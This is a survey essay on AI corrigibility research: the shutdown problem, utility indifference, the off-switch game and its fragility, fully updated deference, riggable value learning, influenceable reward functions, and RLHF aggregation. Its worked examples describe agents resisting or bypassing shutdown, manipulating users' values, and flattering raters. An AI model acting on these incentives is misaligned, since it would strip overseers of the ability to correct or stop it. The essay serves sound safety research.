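The robot in an assistance game has a reason to keep learning what the human wants. It is harder to give the robot a reason to accept shutdown because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is off gets no reward, however much it has learned.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turns this worry into a small formal problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one utility function, possibly mistaken, for the agent's ordinary work, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to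 cause it, build other machines only if they obey the button too, and otherwise do its ordinary work.

The obvious combination applies the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects its work to be worth 10. If shutting down is worth 4, it gains by keeping the programmers away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives, but only until good or bad luck changes what the agent's work is worth.

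Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps them equal by paying the agent compensation whenever someone presses the button:

compensation = expected value of its work if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

An agent with this utility function shuts down when the button is pressed, and it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. But it also has no incentive to make its other machines obey the button, because the compensation covers that loss as well. It also plans as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent rates this plan at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility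 function that met all five conditions.

They had already considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, and rejected the idea in a few lines. Their example is a machine that should maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it assigns no probability to satisfaction being the wrong goal.

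### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took up the idea that MIRI had rejected. In the game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling the human its plan and letting her choose between allowing it and switching the robot off. The plan is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for her.

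*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a digital assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to her.

| Move | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | She gets the hotel whether or not she likes it | 10 |
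| Switch off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | 60% chance that she approves, with an average value of 30, and 40% that she refuses | 18 |

Deferring is worth 8 more than booking because her refusal prevents the bad bookings, which have a 40 per cent chance of occurring and cost 20 on average. Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game* generalises this. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the plan when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, the robot's incentive to defer is

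Δ = min{P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0}

The gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. In the hotel example, the two terms are 18 and 8. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good still gains slightly by asking, for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

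According to Corollary 1, if a robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. The robot loses nothing by asking a human who never makes mistakes, but if she might refuse a plan that it knows to be good, it does better to go ahead without asking.

The robot also has to treat the human's decision whether to switch it off as evidence about whether its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with a bolt of lightning, which might also turn the robot off but has nothing to do with the plan's quality. If the human's choices were equally unrelated to U, deferring would never beat the better of the robot's other two moves, acting immediately or switching itself off.

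### People who make mistakes

Suppose the hotel guest gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. The value of deferring becomes

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This drops to 10 when e is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the assistant books without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people follow the Boltzmann rule, so most of their mistakes occur when little is at stake. With Russell's numbers, the assistant would then keep asking until she was wrong about 36 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

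Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot therefore has little reason to defer when it is confident and the human is erratic. Sometimes we would want this, and the researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

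In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule. They showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. Deferring is better than acting exactly when the harm the human prevents by refusing bad plans exceeds the benefit she loses by refusing good ones.

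So an overcautious user gives the assistant more reason to bypass her than a careless one does. The assistant never gains by bypassing a user who approves every good hotel, even if she also approves most of the bad ones. But it books without asking if she rejects every bad hotel and 45 per cent of the good ones. This is worrying for a safety mechanism because operators who are nervous about a powerful machine may well stop it too often.

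If a designer makes the robot too uncertain about what people want, it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the human, and the reduction was larger when it had more plans to choose from.

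### What perfect obedience costs

We could also build a robot that always obeys. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that can disobey. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot either complies or does something else. It doesn't know her reward function but learns about it from her orders. They proved that a robot with a correct model of her, acting on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if she is rational. If she isn't, it gradually learns to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is largest with the most erratic people, though it takes longer to learn from them.

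This changes when the model is wrong. In simulations where the robot's list of features left out some that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

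They also found a way to detect missing features. A robot that acts on the reward function that best fits its orders should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, since one order is easy to explain. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless, and checked whether it could have explained each one alone. If it often couldn't, it concluded that its model was wrong and kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

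### Listening without obeying

Even a low rate of user error can be enough to stop the assistant from asking. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, still with every value equally likely. Booking at once is now worth 40 on average, and deferring to a rational user is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant stops asking once e passes about 1.2 per cent. A bad phone line could cause that many errors, and so could users deceiving themselves about what they want. For any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough will go ahead without asking.

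Neth accepts that if such an assistant started with reasonable beliefs, it is right not to ask, since the user is more likely to be mistaken than it is. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect us when we can't write down the right reward function, and the right initial beliefs may be just as hard to write down. This seems to me the strongest part of Neth's argument, because it assumes only ordinary human error and an overconfident machine.

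Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. The theorem about free information applies to a machine that hears the answer and then decides for itself. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the assistant in the second example would book the hotel whatever its user told it, so it could hear her answer without deferring to it.

Even a machine's willingness to listen depends on assumptions, because the theorem about free information requires the machine to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in complex cases, so a realistic machine should allow for errors in its updating, which may sometimes make it rational to refuse free information. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, a machine should also avoid information because it might mislead. Neth concludes that anyone trying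 to prove that machines will defer must choose between strong assumptions, which give strong guarantees that may not apply to real machines, and weak assumptions, which prove little. These arguments don't show how often a machine would refuse to listen, but Neth replies that one refusal could be enough if the action is irreversible.

In their 2022 post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the same game's main results also require the assistant to be able to ask without a utility penalty. The assistant stops asking if the penalty exceeds 8 in Russell's example or 0.5 in Neth's.

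### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and kept the others: both players want the same thing, the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and they play only one round.

In their example, someone wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant doesn't, but it can see whether the code for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth

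| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average over both versions. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This pair of policies is worth 7/4 on average, and no other pair does as well.

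A rational human may therefore prefer that a well-meaning assistant not always defer. Always deferring loses nothing if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her everything. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or letting the assistant tell her more, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human can distinguish only 1.x from 2.0, the assistant always asks before running code. When she can also tell 1.0 from 1.1, it runs one of the two types of code without asking. Their payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because they can avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case. Letting the assistant send one additional message can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

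The missed shutdowns in these examples do no harm on average, since the person gets more of what she wants. But an observer couldn't easily tell this assistant from one that bypasses people because it has misunderstood them.

### Fully updated deference

In every version of the game, the machine defers because the human has information that it lacks. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection, which concerns what happens once the machine has learned all it can.

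In Arbital's example, a machine is uncertain which of three goals is correct. It starts pursuing the first, detects its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. The other two now seem equally likely. Suppose the machine could produce 100 units of value by pursuing the right goal and none by pursuing the wrong one, while people would produce 60 without its help.

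| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two remaining goals | 50 |
| Divide its effort equally between them | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the job to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | Nearly 100 |

The machine would shut down if it didn't have the last option, even though people are much worse at the job. That option gives it a reason to resist even before it finishes learning, because if it can predict that it will eventually find out, it should protect itself now.

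Hiding the right goal from the machine doesn't solve this. It was willing to shut down because it believed that people would act on the right goal, so it can learn that goal by watching them. If it believed that their behaviour revealed nothing about the goal, it would have no reason to expect their decisions to be better than its own.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published an exchange on this question between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell replied that staying on to observe people is itself a plan they might object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. He said the machine would ask about that plan too, unless it was certain that staying on was harmless.

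This is correct for the original game, where the human's answer is the only new evidence the robot can get. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose choices are informative.

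Russell's other reply concerned the machine's initial beliefs. The blog post imagines a machine that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour but doesn't know the colour. Once it learns that they like red, it has no uncertainty left about its goal. Russell objected that a machine could reach this state only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If the true goal is among those it considers, and it interprets the evidence correctly, a fully informed machine will know what people want. It would then resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake by people's own standards.

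Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky thinks it would, under any rule for learning values that we currently know how to state. Even a machine with a perfect rule wouldn't let people switch it off, though nobody would need to.

Russell thought a machine with a slightly wrong utility function would be good enough, because people who still got 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would probably be far better off than without it. That is hard to deny, but the argument assumes that a small error in the function causes only a small loss. Soares's animatronics example shows how leaving out one thing can ruin the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also makes an uncorrectable error seem likely, because observing more behaviour cannot correct a wrong assumption about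 how people turn their values into actions.

I think Yudkowsky is right about shutdown. Uncertainty makes a machine cautious while it is learning, but the machine still needs a learning rule that arrives at the right values. Russell makes a good point, though, that finding such a rule should be much easier than writing the values down, just as an algorithm for square roots is simpler than a list of them. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule would be much simpler, but doubted that anyone knew one. A machine that stays uncertain for years would also give people time to improve its rule, unless it foresaw that its uncertainty would end and acted on that prediction.

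### A single wrong sign

The earlier paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a small example in which the machine's model is wrong from the start. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tells the machine what to do. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error gives the machine the formula 2 + 52θ, and its model doesn't allow for such an error.

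| θ | Machine's formula | Probability | Risky action is really worth | Machine thinks it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Wrong sign | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| 1 | Wrong sign | 5% | −50 | 54 |

In the last case, the human tells the machine to take the safe action. The machine correctly infers that θ is 1, which makes the risky action even better by its own formula. This case contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other cases together can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever policy the human follows.

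Adding a shutdown instruction that the machine may ignore changes nothing. The instruction can only provide information about θ, and under the machine's formula the risky path is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, compared with 0 for shutting down. The machine has both features that the off-switch game supports, uncertainty about θ and learning from what the human tells it, but neither helps because the error is in the part of the formula that it treats as known.

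Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it isn't, or 0.9 on average. But this stops working once the machine finds a route that avoids the point where the button works. A faulty machine takes that route, and the value of the game is negative again.

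The simple patches don't work reliably. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy machine shut down too, so it does nothing useful. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the machine's utility, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test for a wrong model. Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

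Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the size of the loss to make the point, and testing would probably reveal an error as crude as a reversed sign. But any mistake that excludes the truth from the machine's hypotheses could have the same effect. The example is consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct, but it shows how much that assumption matters, since people would most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong.

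Reward uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to accept shutdown only when its model of people is roughly right. Carey concluded that the switch should depend on as little of the machine as possible, and recommended a small shutdown module with verified code that overrides everything else. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system could be described within CIRL, but didn't construct one.

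More recent proposals also try to make a machine accept shutdown regardless of what it has learned about people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It gives a method for modifying any goal so that the machine accepts updates. The modified goal meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set, and an extension addresses the remaining condition, which concerns other machines that the machine builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. In both approaches, designers directly specify how the machine responds to its off switch instead of expecting this to follow from uncertainty about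 human values. They still have to get a real machine to adopt the goals they specify, which is the part of value loading that MIRI distinguished from understanding what people want.

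## When values are unknown to their owner, change or conflict

The standard assistance game has one human, who knows her reward function from the start and never changes it. MIRI questioned all three assumptions. Soares asked what a machine should do when its operators don't know what they want, warned that it might turn them into people who are easier to please, and asked whose preferences should count when people disagree. Researchers have since relaxed these assumptions, usually one at a time.

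### People who are still finding out what they like

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who learns her preferences by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem, named after a row of slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks an arm without knowing in advance how well each one pays. In the assistive version, a human asks for an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or a different one. Only the human sees the payoff.

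Suppose Ada has moved abroad and asks the robot for one of the local drinks each morning. The robot may bring her a different one, but only she knows how it tastes. If she already knew her favourite and only occasionally asked for the wrong drink, the robot could bring whatever she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that its total expected regret would then stay finite, however long it served her. With two drinks, one worth 1 more than the other, and an Ada who asks for the better one 80 per cent of the time, the limit is 5. Someone who starts out not knowing her favourite can't do this well in general, because her regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

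The same robot can fail if Ada is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that coffee is worth 1 to her, but doesn't know that the local tea, which varies from cup to cup, is worth 2 on average. Her first cup of tea is awful, so she asks for coffee from then on. The robot counts her requests and serves coffee forever, which loses her an average of 1 a day. If Ada most often asks for the drink that has tasted best so far, a better robot can keep reintroducing every drink at longer and longer intervals and serve her most frequent request the rest of the time. The average regret per day then shrinks to zero.

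Someone who learns badly alone can be easier to help than someone who learns well. Suppose each drink is either good or bad on a given day, and Ada repeats her request after a good one and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, she would keep ordering inferior drinks a fixed share of the time. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last drink was good, so it can follow the best possible bandit strategy and do as well as a player who saw every payoff.

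*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, considers an observer who can only watch a person as she learns what she prefers. If her average regret shrinks to zero, the observer can find her favourite action by assuming it is whatever she did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from guessing this way is at most 1 more than the learner's total regret. But, as with a perfectly rational person, watching her for longer won't show how she ranks the other actions.

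The observer can learn more from someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and whose estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. From how often she chooses each option, the observer can infer all her rewards, up to an added constant. If β is 1 and Ada orders tea 60 per cent of the time, coffee 30 and juice 10, tea is worth log(60/30), or 0.69, more than coffee, and coffee is worth log(30/10), or 1.10, more than juice. Her early orders distort these estimates, but their influence fades. If her total error over T days is about √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error goes to zero.

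In both papers the reward function exists all along, and Ada discovers it by experience. The problem is harder under normative uncertainty, where an operator wants the machine to follow her considered judgement. Soares linked this to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree. Ada may never reach that state, and she cannot learn from payoffs whether she is getting closer.

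Ada's approval afterwards isn't a safe test either, because she might give it only after an invalid but persuasive argument, of the kind Soares warned about, had caused a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. No formal model has captured the difference between a valid argument and a merely persuasive one, or settled which conclusion to use if Ada would reach different ones on reflection depending on which argument she heard first.

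### Learning processes that a machine can rig

CIRL rules out manipulation by fixing the human's reward before play begins. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines what can happen when the answers an agent receives determine its values. In an example based on an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it already knows the answer will be "cake".

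Suppose an agent's values are evenly split between cake and death, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can ask which to value, and it predicts that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. So it kills three people without asking. This agent judges each future by the values it would hold in that future, as Dewey recommended. It goes wrong because predicting the answer doesn't change its values.

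Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u, every action and every fact h, it requires that

expected probability that u is right, given h, after the action = probability that u is right, given h, now

An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is the right answer. The rule must hold for every fact h, or the agent could still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of another, but doesn't know which is right to make, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right one is the harder one, of which it can make only one. Its overall probabilities stay at 50 per cent, but hearing this would cut its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not hear.

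Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the rule. He also proposed compensating an agent whenever its values change, much as utility indifference does for the shutdown button. Such an agent has no reason to block or hasten the change, but it would sacrifice anything it will later value to gain even slightly by its present values.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a general account of the problem. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In their main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine adopts whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. The child can score 10 by the banker's reward function and only 1 by the doctor's, and asking the mother subtracts 1 from either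 score.

| The child asks | Banker's score | Doctor's score | Reward function the child adopts | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father is better according to both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

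An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To prevent this, the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. CIRL assumes this property.

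The researchers also simulated the career example on a small grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them, stayed undecided and went for the money. The agent valued this at 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. A second agent, which followed the answer the mother would give if asked, fetched the stethoscope at once and earned 0.9.

The second agent illustrates a general fix, referring to what people would have said under some fixed policy, such as one in which they never switched the machine on. The machine can't influence those hypothetical answers. But somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can use, which is close to the problem of ontology identification. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would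 therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, when they know least about what could go wrong.

### Values that change

When a person's values change, even a machine that can't manipulate its instructions has to decide which version of those values to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change and the machine's actions can affect it.

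In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at 100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is a net gain. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

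If Bob starts out as a believer, a system that serves his original values keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind, so this objective is less safe than it looks. It can also push people away from their original values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every day of it at −10.

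They compared eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards this even more, because her earlier objections don't count |
| The person at the start | Locks in her starting values |
| The person she would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve on that, and may still influence her |
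| The person at each moment, provided that the machine doesn't alter how her values develop | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

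Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to judging an outcome by the values a person holds at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can then get better ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would serve what people would want after ideal reflection. Carroll and colleagues group it with the objectives that treat one version of a person as correct. Their model covers only the versions of a person that the machine's actions could bring about, so it excludes an ideal self whom nobody could become.

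Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one example, even though the machine is given every reward function and how each action would change it. The objectives either reward influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. The examples do not prove that every possible objective would fail, but the researchers conclude that designers probably have to choose between adding value only where every version of a person would agree and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

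The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers can describe very different cases. If Bob dreaded exercise but would come to love it, many people would want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes in values directly. Bob could then say, for example, that he accepts having his mind changed by evidence but not by repetition.

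### Adding up different people

Soares asked how a machine should resolve conflicts between people, and whether children, animals, and past and future people should count. He left these questions to philosophy. Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons have already adopted a way of resolving conflicts between people, usually without meaning to.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the training data, such as who the rater is, what mood she is in and which instructions she was following. They proved that fitting the usual Bradley–Terry scores to data with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option in a comparison.

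Suppose ten colleagues share a robot that can stock only one drink. Six like coffee best, then tea, then juice. The other four like tea best, then juice, then coffee.

| Drink | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Tea | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 70% |
| Juice | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 20% |

Coffee has the highest average value, and it beats each of the other drinks by six votes to four. But tea has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to juice. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, a reward model would score tea about 0.3 above coffee. It would predict that 58 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, when only 40 per cent do. Without the comparisons involving juice, the model would score coffee above tea.

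Tea is a defensible choice because it gives everybody something. The problem is that nobody decided to favour compromise over the average or the majority. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which badly hurts the few who need them.

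The Borda count does agree with the average when people's departures from the average value follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. Otherwise, no method can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. If the six valued coffee at 3 instead of 10, every comparison would stay the same, but coffee's average would drop to 1.8 and tea would be best.

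Raters can also gain by lying. If the six pretended to like juice more than tea, tea's Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and coffee would win with 60. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions that the comparison with voting is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect more data.

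Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each option instead of one, so that disagreement becomes visible. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This helps when caution is the right response to disagreement, but it wouldn't settle which drink the robot should stock.

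### Whether there is a reward function to find

All these models give each person a reward function, at least at any one moment. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to deny that people have one. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all. If Berlin was right, the "true utility function" that the assistant in an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. Making the assistant uncertain about the reward doesn't help, because it still assumes that the person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one.

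Suppose Ada has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly parents. She may think the two equally good, be unsure which is better, or believe that they can't be measured against each other. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a machine can't tell these cases apart by studying her behaviour. In each case she either goes or stays, and a reward model records her choice as a preference.

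*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the use of preferences more broadly. It argues that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix people's values with other things, such as addiction, and that every method for filtering these out relies on ethical concepts from outside the theory. These concepts serve much the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

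Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. This avoids having to put a number on everything Ada cares about. But *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that the standards of a role can be incommensurable too. An assistant's duties to be candid and to be kind, for example, may conflict just as Ada's values do.

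Defenders of assistance games can drop the assumption that a single number captures how much a person values an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes letting people answer that they can't compare two options, since forcing them to choose can make a rational person look irrational. Each option then has a list of scores, one for each value, and beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If the job abroad scores 8 for career and 2 for family, and staying scores 3 and 9, neither beats the other. A different job that scores 7 and 1 is worse than the job abroad on both, so the robot can reject it without weighing career against family.

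Spizzirri objects that methods of this kind only postpone the problem. A machine that has to act must eventually weight the values, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and it can't ask about everything. This difficulty is serious for a machine that makes thousands of decisions affecting many people, but less so for Ada's robot, which can leave the decision about the job to her. People make such choices without a common scale. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed objectives are often adequate for limited tasks under human supervision.

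Spizzirri wants more autonomous machines to have values that never stop developing through contact with people, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable. This approach would also have to overcome the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified. The more freely people can keep reshaping a machine's values, the more the machine may gain by influencing them.

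## What language models already know about human preferences

Soares described a hypothetical learner that asks about wind and elevation long before it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains. A formula for choosing questions doesn't prevent this, because someone still has to tell the machine which candidate reward functions are plausible.

Soares saw two possible solutions. Researchers could study how people learn concepts from very few examples. Alternatively, a machine with a good enough model of people "may already have the data needed", and the difficulty would be getting it to use that data in exactly the right way. No machine had such a model in 2015, but language models have since learned a great deal about people from human writing, so researchers can test whether these models have the data and whether the difficulty is getting them to use it correctly.

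### Judging behaviour from a short description

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 in place of a reward function. In the prompt, they described a task, conveyed the user's objective through a few examples or a short phrase, reported what a learning agent had done, and asked whether this met the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

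In one task, the agent had to accept or reject another player's offer to split a sum of money. The simulated users had different standards, such as refusing anything below 30 per cent of the total or refusing unfair offers below $10. A single example can fit more than one standard, since a user who turns down $5 out of $50 may object to the share or to the amount. Given one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 judged new offers accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points.

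| Task | GPT-3's judgements that were correct | Comparison method's judgements that were correct | Accuracy of agent trained on GPT-3's judgements | Accuracy of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting money | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing fair or efficient outcomes in two-player games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiating in a given style | 90% | 50% | 80% | 84% |

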